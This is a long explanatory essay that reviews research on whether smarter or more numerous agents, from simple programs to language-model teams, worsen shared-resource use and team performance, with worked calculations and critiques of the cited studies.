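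Suppose many programs choose between two identical servers, using information that is exact but one minute old. If each program reconsiders once a minute on average, the formula gives a server's share of the programs as swinging between 18 and 82 per cent, because many more programs join a server before they learn that it has become the busier one. The share stays between 45 and 55 per cent if each program reconsiders only once every ten minutes, or if it still reconsiders once a minute but the information is only six seconds old. Faster reactions and older information therefore both widen the swings.

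In this model, making agents react faster is harmful unless their information also becomes fresher. Better information is one remedy, but it has limits. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) points out that information is always at least as old as the time a message takes to arrive, however much agents communicate, and that processing more messages takes resources.

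In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman described another cure. They rewarded programs for using effective strategies, so those strategies spread. The nearly uniform population became diverse, and the chaos gave way to a stable division of the resources. Youssefmir and Huberman illustrate this with 100 strategies that use information of different ages. At first, 99 per cent of the programs use the newest information available, and their choices fluctuate chaotically. As programs switch to strategies that earn more, the population settles into a stable mixture. The system works better once the programs gain the ability to choose between strategies.

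The stability doesn't always last. In simulations with 5,000 programs, Youssefmir and Huberman saw sudden bursts of instability. Many mixtures of strategies are stable, but as programs keep switching strategies, the population sometimes drifts into an unstable one. When programs switched more often, the system recovered faster but became unstable more often.

A designer can also make the programs respond less sharply. In *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments*, Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues (2004) extended the model to more agents and resources and stabilised it by averaging the payoffs. In *Efficiency through disinformation*, Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam studied servers that give their clients false information about waiting times. This reduces the swings in load, but increases random fluctuations and makes the system slower to adapt when conditions change.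 Making information less precise is therefore useful mainly when nobody can make it fresher.

### Agents that see fewer options

Roychowdhury, Arora and Sen (1996) concluded in *Effects of Local Information on Group Behavior* that agents sharing several identical resources can reach a stable, even division faster if the designer deliberately keeps them ignorant of some of the resources. In the study, the penalty for using a resource is proportional to the number of agents on it, so each agent wants to move to a less crowded one.

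In an invented example, ninety programs share ten computers, with ten programs on each of the first nine and none on the last. A program that detects a less crowded computer moves there half the time. If every program can check all ten computers, about 45 move to the empty one, which becomes by far the most crowded. If each program can check only its own computer and the next one along, only the ten programs beside the empty computer detect it. About five of them move, and the programs are then spread more evenly than before.

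A similar effect appears in robot swarms. *Local estimation vs global information* compares two swarms whose robots divide themselves among regions with different amounts of work. The robots in one swarm know exactly how many workers and how much work each region has, while those in the other estimate this from local interactions. The swarm that relies on estimates does better.

In the example with 90 programs, however, ignorance helps only because the programs follow a bad rule for moving. If all of them could see the empty computer and each moved with a probability of one in ten, about nine would move, leaving about nine on every computer. This would be faster than waiting for the news to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Even selfish programs would choose almost the same probability if they could predict what the others would do. When each of the others moves with a probability of about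 9 per cent, the new computer is likely to be as crowded as a program's own, so the program gains nothing by moving. The best result in this example comes from programs that see every option and also reason about how many others see the same options.

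## Whether smarter agents overload a limited resource more often

When everyone wants the same bar, charging point or power supply, an agent can only try to use it or go without, whereas a program that finds one computer busy can try another. To choose well, the agent has to guess how many others will hold back, while they are guessing the same thing.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) uses the El Farol bar to study how people reason when they can't work out the answer by logic. Each of a hundred people wants to go only if fewer than 60 will turn up, but knows only how many came in past weeks. If everyone believed a newspaper forecast of 30, all hundred would go, and if everyone believed a forecast of 90, nobody would. Any forecast that everyone believed and acted on would therefore be wrong, however clever the method behind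 it.

Arthur therefore gave his simulated agents different rules of thumb. One rule predicts the same attendance as last week, another averages the last four weeks, and another subtracts last week's figure from 100, so 35 becomes 65. Each agent received a random handful of rules and followed the one that had predicted best so far. For one sample history, four of Arthur's seven example rules lead an agent to go and three lead it to stay home.

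Average attendance settled at about 60. When too many rules predicted a crowd, people stayed away from the bar, which made those rules less credible. On average, 60 per cent of the rules in use predicted attendance below 60 and 40 per cent predicted attendance above it, though individual agents kept changing their rules. Arthur said he would be surprised if more intelligent ways of predicting made any qualitative difference.

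In *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, Zambrano (2004) ran Arthur's original code for the bar problem for 10,000 weeks. Mean attendance was 59.07 and the median was 60. He also treated the predictions as moves in a game and proved that the median is 60 in every equilibrium, with the mean at most one person away. On average, therefore, agents with rough rules of thumb fill the bar about as full as perfectly rational players would.

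However, attendance varied widely from week to week, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 12.8 people. It crossed the median 7,901 times, compared with about 5,000 expected in a random order, so busy and quiet weeks usually alternated. A newcomer who went after every busy week and stayed home after every quiet one would have chosen correctly about 79 per cent of the time, until enough others did the same.

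### How similar decisions make demand swing

Demand varies more when agents tend to make the same choice at the same time. If each of N agents requests a resource with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two agents' choices, then

variance of demand = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. A correlation of 0 means knowing one agent's choice doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means they always make the same choice.

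If a hundred people each go to the bar with a probability of 60 per cent and choose independently, attendance has a variance of 24 and a standard deviation of 4.9. If r is only 0.06, the part in brackets rises to about 6.9 and the standard deviation to about 12.9, almost exactly what Zambrano measured. Such a weak correlation would be hard to notice between two people, but across the 4,950 pairs in a group of a hundred, it more than doubles the standard deviation. If r is 1, either everyone goes or nobody does.

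The ideal correlation is slightly negative, at −1/99. Each person who goes then makes the others slightly less likely to go, so the variance is zero and exactly 60 people turn up every week. Extra ability can therefore do harm if it makes agents more alike, but it can help if agents use it to do what the others aren't doing.

### A full bar isn't always a well-used one

Challet, Marsili and Ottino (2003) showed in *Shedding light on El Farol* that even agents with no intelligence can get the average attendance right. If each agent follows a rule drawn at random from all possible rules, about 60 per cent of the agents will go, so about 60 people turn up on average. Challet and colleagues argue that the hard part is reducing the swings around that average.

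An average attendance of 60 isn't a good target if everyone who goes enjoys the evening when at most 60 people turn up, and nobody does otherwise. None of these papers makes the following calculation. If each person goes with a probability of 60 per cent, the bar is overcrowded in 46 per cent of weeks, and about 30 people enjoy themselves in an average week. If each person tosses a fair coin instead, average attendance falls to 50, but the bar is overcrowded in fewer than 2 per cent of weeks and about 49 people enjoy themselves in an average week. At most about 30 of Arthur's agents would enjoy themselves in an average week, because the bar is too busy in roughly half of their weeks.

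Bell (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment*, reached a similar conclusion for one set of payoffs. In equilibrium, each agent goes with probability 0.6, but they would all earn more on average if each went with probability of about 0.5. Like the drivers in Braess's network, each agent ignores the harm its choice may do to the others.

### More computation, wider swings

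Rand and Stonedahl tested their hypothesis by giving each of the hundred agents ten rules of its own. Each rule predicts the next week's attendance by multiplying the attendance in each of the last ten weeks by a weight and adding up the results. Between weeks, the agent improves its rules with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on breeding. The algorithm favours the rules that would have predicted recent attendance best, combines pairs of them and occasionally changes a weight at random.

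Rand and Stonedahl measured computation by the number of generations that each agent bred per week, from 0 to 20. They ran the simulation 30 times at each setting, with each run lasting 500 weeks, and recorded the last 100 weeks. Average attendance was 57.69 with no breeding and 56.52 with ten generations a week, close to the 56.32 that an earlier team had found with a similar method. The overall decline was statistically significant, though not every difference between neighbouring settings was.

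They also counted how many people enjoyed themselves each week, which was zero whenever the bar was overcrowded. This number fell more clearly as computation increased, and attendance swung more widely. Average attendance fell by only about one person in 58, so the wider swings probably caused most of the drop in enjoyment.

This is a fair test of upgrading a whole population, because every agent gained the same amount of computation, the bar and the agents' goals stayed the same, and the measures didn't guarantee the result. The explanation for the wider swings is less well supported. Rand and Stonedahl suspected that the agents' rules had become more alike, but they didn't measure this, and they say the cause needs further study.

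The experiment also tests only half of Rand and Stonedahl's hypothesis, which was that the bar's use rises with computation and then falls. Even agents that don't breed new rules can choose among ten, so the simulation begins after the supposed rise. The evidence for the rise is that average attendance is only 50 when agents toss coins, but coin-tossers do very well when measured by the number of people who enjoy themselves. Rand and Stonedahl assume that attendance would also average 50 with perfectly rational agents, while Zambrano's proof puts it at about 60. The experiment does establish that the bar's use declines between 0 and 20 generations of new rules a week for one method of learning.

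### When a longer memory helps

In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the bar problem into the minority game, as Arthur recounts in *The El Farol Bar Problem*. An odd number of agents each choose one of two groups, and those in the smaller group win a point. Researchers can vary how many past rounds the agents remember while keeping everything else the same.

Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated this game with 101 agents in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*. Each agent had two randomly drawn lookup tables that listed which group to join after every possible sequence of recent winning groups. It used whichever table would have picked the winning group more often so far.

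When agents remembered only a few rounds, the group sizes swung far more than they would have if everyone had tossed a coin. The swings shrank as memory increased, and were smallest at six rounds, well below the coin-tossing level. With still longer memories, they slowly grew back to the coin-tossing level but did not noticeably exceed it. Extra memory therefore helped the whole population only up to six rounds.

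Short memories cause agents to crowd into the same group. Suppose that group 1 wins after a particular sequence. Every table that recommended group 1 gains a point, so the next time the sequence appears, an agent joins group 1 if either of its tables recommends it. About three-quarters of the agents, or some 76, have such a table and join group 1. That leaves only 25 winners in the other group, compared with about 46 if the agents chose by tossing coins. The tables that recommended the other group then gain a point, which cancels out the preference, and the cycle begins again.

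When agents remember two rounds, there are only 16 possible tables, so about a dozen of the 101 agents hold each one. When they remember six, there are more than a billion billion tables, and hardly any two agents share one. In this game, agents with less memory behave more alike, which is the opposite of what Rand and Stonedahl suspected about computation.

The best memory length also depends on the number of agents. Challet and colleagues calculated that the swings are smallest when 2^m is about a third of the number of agents, where m is the number of rounds they remember. For 101 agents, this gives a memory of about five rounds, close to the six in Savit's simulations. If the population doubles, the best memory is one round longer. *Percolation and depinning transitions in cut-and-paste models of adaptation* reports that agents start to do better than coin-tossers when 2^m is about 0.21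 times the number of agents, which for 101 agents falls between four and five rounds. Giving every agent one more round of memory could therefore improve the system, make it worse or hardly affect it, depending on how many agents there are.

Longer memories also helped in a version of the bar that Atilgan and Atilgan simulated in *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol*. Average attendance began near 50 when agents knew little about the past and rose as they learned more. It reached the bar's capacity of 60 if agents dropped a rule as soon as it failed and picked another at random, but levelled off below 60 if they chose rules by their past success. Choosing rules more carefully thus left the bar emptier on average, though average attendance is a poor measure of how many people enjoyed themselves.

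### A learner that does better alone

Bell compared three ways of learning when to visit the bar. At first, 29 of the 30 agents visited with a fixed probability of 61 per cent, which made going slightly less rewarding than staying home. The remaining agent had to learn this from experience. It quickly learned to stay home when it used a standard method from computer science. With either of two cruder methods from economics, it at first went more often, until it was going about 80 per cent of the time.

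The ranking reversed when many agents learned at once. Groups of crude learners often settled quickly on a stable average attendance, even though individual agents were slow and erratic. Groups of standard learners often overcrowded the bar in the early and middle parts of the simulation. The standard method helped a single agent when the others had fixed habits, but a population using it could do worse for a long time.

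### Language models that share a supply

In Mori and Johnson's experiment, three or four language-model agents share a supply that can serve one or two of them each round. The agents can't communicate, but they know the number of agents and the supply's capacity, and they see the demand in the last five to ten rounds. An agent scores +1 if it requests a unit and demand stays within capacity, or if it holds back and demand exceeds capacity. Otherwise it scores −1.

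Mori and Johnson carried out 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with 154 agents in total. The smaller models were GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger were GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared the results with a capacity-matching baseline, in which each agent requests a unit with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. The table gives the main comparison, in which four agents shared a capacity of two.

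| Agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Larger language models | 72.5% |
| Smaller language models | 53.8% |
| Capacity-matching baseline | 31.25% |

The baseline here amounts to four fair coins, which show three or four heads in 5 of their 16 possible results.

Mori and Johnson warn that their runs varied in the number of agents, the capacity, how they added randomness and the personality the prompt gave each agent, such as optimist or pessimist, as well as in model size. The mix of these other conditions may have differed between the larger and smaller models. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the comparison.

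Different prompts alone could easily produce a gap as large as the one between the larger and smaller models. In groups of three larger models sharing one unit, cautious agents overloaded the supply in 25 per cent of rounds, contrarians in 70 per cent, agents told that patterns repeat in 81 per cent and optimists in 89 per cent. That range of 64 percentage points is more than three times the gap between model sizes.

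Size also isn't the same as capability. The "large" group includes an April 2024 version of GPT-4-turbo, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released a year later, counts as small. All of these models are now old, so the experiment doesn't show how current ones would behave.

### Correlation or too many requests?

Mori and Johnson blame the overloads on agents reasoning similarly, but simple calculations that aren't in their paper show that this can't be the whole explanation.

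When four agents share a capacity of two, an overload requires at least three requests. If overloads occur in 72.5 per cent of rounds, average demand must be at least 3 × 0.725, or 2.175 requests per round, even if nobody requests anything in the other rounds. That exceeds the capacity. If average demand had been two, overloads could have occurred in at most two-thirds of rounds, however closely the agents' choices coincided. The larger models must therefore have requested too often on average.

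Agents can overload the supply as often as the larger models did without their choices being correlated. Four agents that each requested a unit 74 per cent of the time, independently of one another, would do so at about the same rate. Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity also suggests that correlation was weak. In the groups of three with a shared personality, the measure was between 2.88 and 2.98, where 3 means no correlation, so the typical correlation was only about 0.06 to 0.14 in size. Mori and Johnson caution that this measure reveals little about agents that request in nearly every round, because such agents can all be greedy without the remaining variation in their choices being correlated.

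The payoffs also encourage overload. Suppose all four agents request with the same probability p. In equilibrium, requesting and holding back must be equally likely to win. A request wins if at most one of the other three agents also makes one, and holding back wins if all three do. So

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

which gives p ≈ 0.65. The supply then overloads in about 57 per cent of rounds, even though every agent is choosing as well as it can for itself. The smaller models came close to this figure. The larger ones exceeded it, so the payoffs can't fully explain their result, but nobody was paying either group to minimise overload.

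*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* instructed its agents to maximise their own payoff. As in the social dilemmas discussed earlier, judging them by the safety of the supply therefore doesn't separate a failure to coordinate from a difference in goals. The payoffs in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) give agents an even stronger incentive to go to the bar. Going earns 10 points if there is room and loses 2 if there isn't, while staying home earns 1, so going is worthwhile on average if the bar has room more than one time in four. Selfish players who made no mistakes would overcrowd a large bar about three-quarters of the time if they all chose at random with the same probability of going.

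Overload is also an incomplete measure of function. Four agents that never requested anything would never overload the supply, but they would leave it unused. Three of Mori and Johnson's more cautious agents went 100 rounds without obtaining a single unit. A better measure is how many units reach the agents. If an overloaded round serves nobody, the capacity-matching baseline of coin flips delivers an average of one unit per round, out of a possible two. The larger models delivered at most 0.55 and the smaller ones at most 0.92, so both groups did worse than the baseline on this measure too.

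### A table that doesn't match the headline

Another part of the paper casts doubt on the 72.5 per cent figure. Mori and Johnson sorted their 154 agents into three types by behaviour. The "Opportunistic" type requested the resource in 85 per cent of rounds on average, the "Aggressive" type in 59 per cent and the "Conservative" type in 20 per cent. They classified 19 of the 20 agents in the experiments with four larger models as Aggressive.

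On average, an Aggressive agent made a request during an overload in only 20.6 per cent of rounds. But if the supply overloads in 72.5 per cent of rounds and every overload involves at least three of the four agents, the average agent must make a request during an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Even if 23 of the 42 Aggressive agents had never taken part in an overload, the other 19 would have raised the average for the type above 23 per cent.

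The two figures can't describe the same runs. The 20 agents may have come from runs with a different capacity, or one of the numbers may be wrong. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which, and Mori and Johnson share their code only on request.

In an earlier experiment, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 language-model agents could move around and talk to each other. Mori and Johnson report that the agents formed social groups and that attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity. The experiment didn't compare models of different sizes, so it doesn't test the claim that larger ones do worse.

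### Seven small models and a well-tuned coin

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies much simpler agents, of a kind that might run on a phone or in a car without an internet connection. Seven agents share a supply that can serve between one and six of them. Each agent uses a language model with 124 to 410 million parameters, such as GPT-2, to read recent demand as a string of digits and predict the next digit. Other software turns this prediction into a probability that the supply will have room. The agent is disposed either to follow the prediction or to do the opposite, and a weighted random draw determines its final choice.

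Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Identical agents that choose independently.
2. Identical agents that learn by adjusting their dispositions.
3. Agents with different language models but no learning.
4. Agents with different models that also learn.
5. Agents with different models that learn, sense what others are like and form groups with similar agents.

Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels mathematically. For each of the others, he ran 20 simulations of 500 rounds at every capacity. When the supply could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the first level overloaded it least and the second level most. When it could serve more than half, the fourth and fifth levels did best, with almost no overloads. He concludes that sophistication hurts when a resource is scarce and helps when it is plentiful.

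However, the agents at the first level benefit from reasoning done in advance. They act like weighted coins, which Johnson has set to request the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, although he says that the agents in his scenario know neither number. Agents at the higher levels have to learn what to do from experience.

We can see how much this matters by comparing two sets of seven coins, one tuned to capacity and the other fair. Neither set has any intelligence. The percentages in the table are calculations, not results from Johnson's paper.

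| Capacity | Overloads with tuned coins | Overloads with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Tuned coins do better than fair coins when capacity is scarce and worse when it is plentiful. The two perform equally at a ratio of 0.5, where the tuned coin is a fair coin. Tuned coins don't benefit from more capacity because they request more often as capacity grows.

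Johnson's fifth-level agents behaved much like fair coins. Their average demand stayed at about three or four requests when capacity was plentiful, and with a capacity of one they overloaded the supply in 91.5 per cent of rounds, close to the 94 per cent for fair coins. Much of the crossover may therefore reflect how often the agents made requests rather than their sophistication. At high capacities they rarely overloaded the supply, but they also left some of it unused. With a capacity of six and only three or four requests, two or three units go to waste.

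The difference between the fourth and fifth levels is better evidence, because Johnson used the same random seeds for both and changed only the sensing and grouping. When the resource was scarce, with a capacity of two, adding sensing and grouping reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points. The agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own, which prevented all seven from trying to use the resource at once. With plentiful capacity, the same groups made overloads slightly more common.

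The levels add learning, variety and sensing, but none uses a stronger language model than the others, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would do better or worse. Johnson relies on his earlier work with Mori for his claim about model capability. No other research group seems to have repeated either experiment yet.

Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system failed. With a capacity of one, fifth-level agents that followed their models' predictions won 84.2 per cent of rounds. But not asking for the resource during an overload counts as a win, and the supply was usable in only 8.5 per cent of rounds, so these agents must have earned at least nine-tenths of their wins by not asking.

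Based on his results, Johnson suggests that a city with seven electric cars should give them all the same cheap software if it has two charging stations, but invest in varied, learning agents if it has five. Johnson co-founded a firm that advises on the use of AI, but says he didn't develop the findings for it.

The simple software works only if somebody tells it how many cars and stations there are, and a city that knows both numbers would do better with a timetable. If seven cars each decided by flipping a suitably weighted coin, they would overload two stations in 32 per cent of rounds. A timetable that gave each car two turns in every seven rounds would never overload the stations or leave one idle. Johnson rules out a central coordinator because these devices can't rely on a connection, but the cars could store the timetable in advance and would then need only a clock.

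## What stronger members add to a team with a common goal

Friends on a pub quiz team share one prize and all want the right answer. Unlike players in a social dilemma, none of them gains by holding back. If stronger members made such a team perform worse, conflicting interests couldn't be the reason.

People who warn about teams of capable agents often treat three claims as one: stronger members make a team worse, extra members make it worse, and a strong agent gains less from a team than a weak one does. All three claims are about the same few scores, which are invented here.

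| | Alone | Team of three | Team of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| Stronger model | 80% | 78% | 70% |

The stronger model does better in every column, so in this example stronger members improve the team. Both teams do worse with nine members than with three. The weaker model gains 15 points by working in a team of three, while the stronger model loses 2. The team of stronger models is still 23 points ahead, so that loss alone doesn't show that capable agents make bad teams.

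### Strong agents gain less from a team

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 configurations of language model, team structure and task set, keeping prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. A model's score when it worked alone was the most robust predictor of whether a team would help. Above a certain score, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 per cent of validation configurations. Kim and colleagues call it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

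*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025 preprint) puts the threshold at about 45 per cent. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. In the others, agents debate, report to a manager, or report to a manager and also talk to each other. The table gives its average success rates, and the last column shows the relative change from a single agent for the best and worst team structures.

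| Task | One agent | Best team | Change, best to worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% to +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% to −35% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% to −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% to −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% to −70% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% to −11% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent can look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A team might use up its budget on messages by assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everybody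 can already see.

The 45 per cent threshold doesn't explain every result. Single agents scored well above it on office tasks, yet the best team did slightly better. On command-line work, where single agents scored well below the threshold, teams with a manager did much worse than a single agent. With only six sets of tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effect of a task that can't be divided among agents.

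The preprint also estimates how much each structure amplifies errors: 17.2 times when agents work separately, 7.8 when they debate, 5.1 when they have a manager and also talk to each other, and 4.4 when they only have a manager. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from records of the agents' runs. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, instead describe them as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. The figures can't mean that teams fail 17 times as often, because single agents already failed 53 per cent of the time. Agents working separately failed 63 per cent of the time, about 1.2 times as often, and teams that debated or had a manager failed about as often as a single agent.

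Kim and Liu's January 2026 post describes 180 configurations on four sets of tasks and a formula for predicting performance that explains 51 per cent of the variation. In the journal version, which has six sets of tasks, that falls to 37 per cent. In both versions, the formula correctly predicts the best structure for 87 per cent of the configurations that the researchers held back. The gains on financial analysis and the losses on Minecraft hardly changed between versions.

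In the preprint by Kim and colleagues, average performance rose with a model's general score on tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, whichever structure the agents used. The preprint compares each team with the same model working alone, so a strong model can do worse in a team than alone and still form a better team than a weak model does. Such a drop therefore doesn't show that stronger members make a team worse.

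### How debate can help weak agents and hurt strong ones

A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows how both can be true. Suppose that in each round of debate, an agent with a wrong answer has a chance a of switching to the right one, and an agent with a right answer has a chance b of being talked out of it. Debate then moves the agents' accuracy towards

a / (a + b)

The arithmetic is the same as for the model that kept rechecking its own answer. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, accuracy moves towards 60 per cent. One round raises agents that start at 40 per cent to 50 per cent and lowers agents that start at 80 per cent to 70 per cent, which leaves the stronger agents 20 points ahead. If both groups have the same values of a and b, and these add up to less than 1, the stronger group stays ahead however long the debate lasts. Stronger agents may also be harder to talk out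 of a right answer, in which case they would lose less accuracy.

### Is the 45 per cent threshold real?

Part of the pattern could be a statistical accident. Suppose two models each have a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, alone or in a team. In a test of 20 tasks, one happens to solve 12 alone and the other 8, while both teams solve 10. The model that looks stronger seems to lose two tasks by joining a team, and the other seems to gain two. Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks per configuration for the two sets they used to validate the threshold, and each score was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

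The preprint's own checks also weaken the case. Kim and colleagues calculate the threshold from a term in their formula that makes extra agents less useful as the single-agent score rises. If that term had no real effect, a result this strong would turn up about 0.4 per cent of the time by their ordinary calculation, but 10.5 per cent of the time when they allow for results on the same set of tasks being related. The второй figure is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard. Two other terms that involve the single-agent score pass this stricter check. One shows only that configurations score higher where a single agent scores higher, which isn't evidence that strong agents gain less from a team. The other gives some support to that claim, because it suggests that structures that amplify errors do relatively worse as the single-agent score rises. But it doesn't pass a separate correction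 for testing 19 terms at once, and the 45 per cent figure doesn't come from it.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on about 7,950 customer-service conversations. A language model played the customer. In each team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another operated the database, and a third advised on company policy. Yang and Shi avoided the problem of lucky scores by measuring a model's capability on kinds of conversation other than the one they were testing.

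The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, with an average loss of 28 percentage points in the main analysis. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on computing in those cases, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. They couldn't determine whether stronger models lost more, because their estimate was compatible with losses that grew steeply with model strength, were unrelated to it or even shrank.

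The team also had a design fault. The planner never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. A better-designed team might have lost less, so the experiment is stronger evidence against that team than against teamwork in general.

The gains from teamwork can also be misleading, because a team often has more chances to be right than the single model it is compared with. Five agents that talk for two rounds produce about ten answers, while the single model gives one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and take a vote. On one group of tests, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the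 time, five debating agents 71.5 per cent, and a vote on the answers those agents had given before they debated 74.7 per cent.

### When a team gets too large

Adding members to a team differs from improving the ones it already has. NTT Research, the research arm of a Japanese telecoms company, tested groups of 4 to 128 agents on a puzzle called the Flag Game. Each agent sees a small part of a hidden flag, and the group has to work out which country it belongs to. Shaw reports in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, a write-up for the company, that accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents and then declined.

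A larger group of agents sees more of the flag but also produces more interpretations of it. A patch of red beside white could belong to several flags, and agents that favour the same wrong country can reinforce one another. In one run, a group of 16 agreed on the right answer, while a group of 64 split between two answers. The researchers count a group as polarised if no answer has strong support and at least two each have the support of a quarter or more of the agents.

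If agents answered a yes-or-no question independently, and each was right more than half the time, a majority vote would become more accurate as the group grew (ignoring ties). The decline in the Flag Game therefore needs another explanation, such as agents' influence on each other or the number of plausible wrong answers. The decline was found in one artificial puzzle, and Shaw says the best number of agents depends on the task, the models and how they communicate.

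Communication also takes up a larger share of a fixed budget as a team grows. Kim and colleagues estimate, based on teams of up to four agents, that six agents would need about 69 turns to finish a task and ten would need about 157, compared with about 7 for a single agent. In a separate test on web research, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, did best with seven agents and worse with nine.

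Even two agents may do worse than one if they divide the work badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang as saying that today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. She attributes this to a lack of social intelligence, not a lack of coding skill. If she is right, a model that improves only at coding may gain little as a teammate, though it won't necessarily get worse.

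In the Flag Game, a stronger member could help a great deal. The best arrangement had GPT-4o agents look at the flag and report to a manager running GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model with better reasoning. With GPT-4o as the manager, the same arrangement did much worse. In web research, however, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers mattered more than a strong manager. Flag Game observers only have to describe what they see, and the manager does most of the reasoning, whereas the workers in web research have to find the evidence themselves.

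### Agents that make the same mistakes

Stronger members can still make a team worse if they are also more alike. Suppose three agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 75 per cent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The vote is right if all three are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

If three agents that are each right 80 per cent of the time but always make the same mistakes replace them, the second and third votes add nothing, so the team is also right 80 per cent of the time. The team is 4 points less accurate than before, even though each member is 5 points more accurate.

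The loss comes from the shared mistakes. If the new agents made their mistakes independently, the vote would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that they all give the same answer on a random share c of the questions and answer independently on the rest. The accuracy of their vote is then 0.80c + 0.896(1 − c), which falls below the old team's 84 per cent only if c is greater than about 0.54. A moderate overlap therefore still leaves the new team ahead in this example, whereas even a weak correlation between a hundred people's decisions greatly widened the swings at the bar.

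Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known argument for diversity in 2004. They imagined problem solvers who take turns improving a solution. Each solver can improve some solutions but gets stuck on others, and the next solver starts where the last one stopped. For an invented example, suppose there are three designs for a bridge, A, B and C, worth 50, 90 and 100. Alice can turn A into B but can't improve B. Bob can turn B into C but can't improve A. Starting from a random design, Alice alone averages 93 and Bob alone averages 83. Two copies of Alice still average 93, while Alice and Bob together always reach C.

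Hong and Page's theorem generalises this example. It assumes that solvers agree about which solutions are better, that no solver always finds the best solution, that any other solution can be improved by at least one solver, and that one type of solver does better on average than every other type. Hong and Page draw a very large pool of solvers at random from a limited number of types, with many copies of each. If the pool is large enough, a team of its top performers contains only copies of the best type, so its members all get stuck at the same solutions. A random team of the same size, if large enough, contains every type and always finds the best solution.

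In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial, because its assumptions put everyone the team needs into the random group and fill the group of top performers with clones. She also argued that Hong and Page's computer simulation, in which the top performers weren't clones, showed the value of randomness, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that groups chosen for their diversity could do better than randomly chosen ones, which suggests that diversity itself helps.

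Thompson's point about clones is a good reason not to apply the theorem directly to human teams, since a company's ten best engineers aren't copies of one person. The objection is weaker for AI, because developers often build a team by running several copies of the best model. Still, the theorem shows only that diversity *can* beat ability. In other simulations, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the result depends on how random the problem is. When similar solutions have similar values, skill carries over better from one part of the problem to another, and a group of the best solvers can outperform a diverse one.

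Leandro Marcolino, Albert Jiang and Milind Tambe tested the idea on the board game Go in 2013. Their teams voted on every move, and a team of different Go programs could play better than a team of copies of the strongest program. They proved that a mixed team can do this only if at least one weaker program is more likely than the strongest to find the best move in some positions. In their simulations, both diversity and strength improved a team.

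Results from recent language models are mixed. Shaw reports that in Flag Game groups of eight, mixtures of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than eight copies of either model, so replacing the last GPT-4o agents in the best mixture with GPT-5.4 would have made that group worse. GPT-4o relied more on what it saw, while GPT-5.4 considered more alternative explanations. Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a manager scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, but a difference that small could be chance in a test of 100 tasks.

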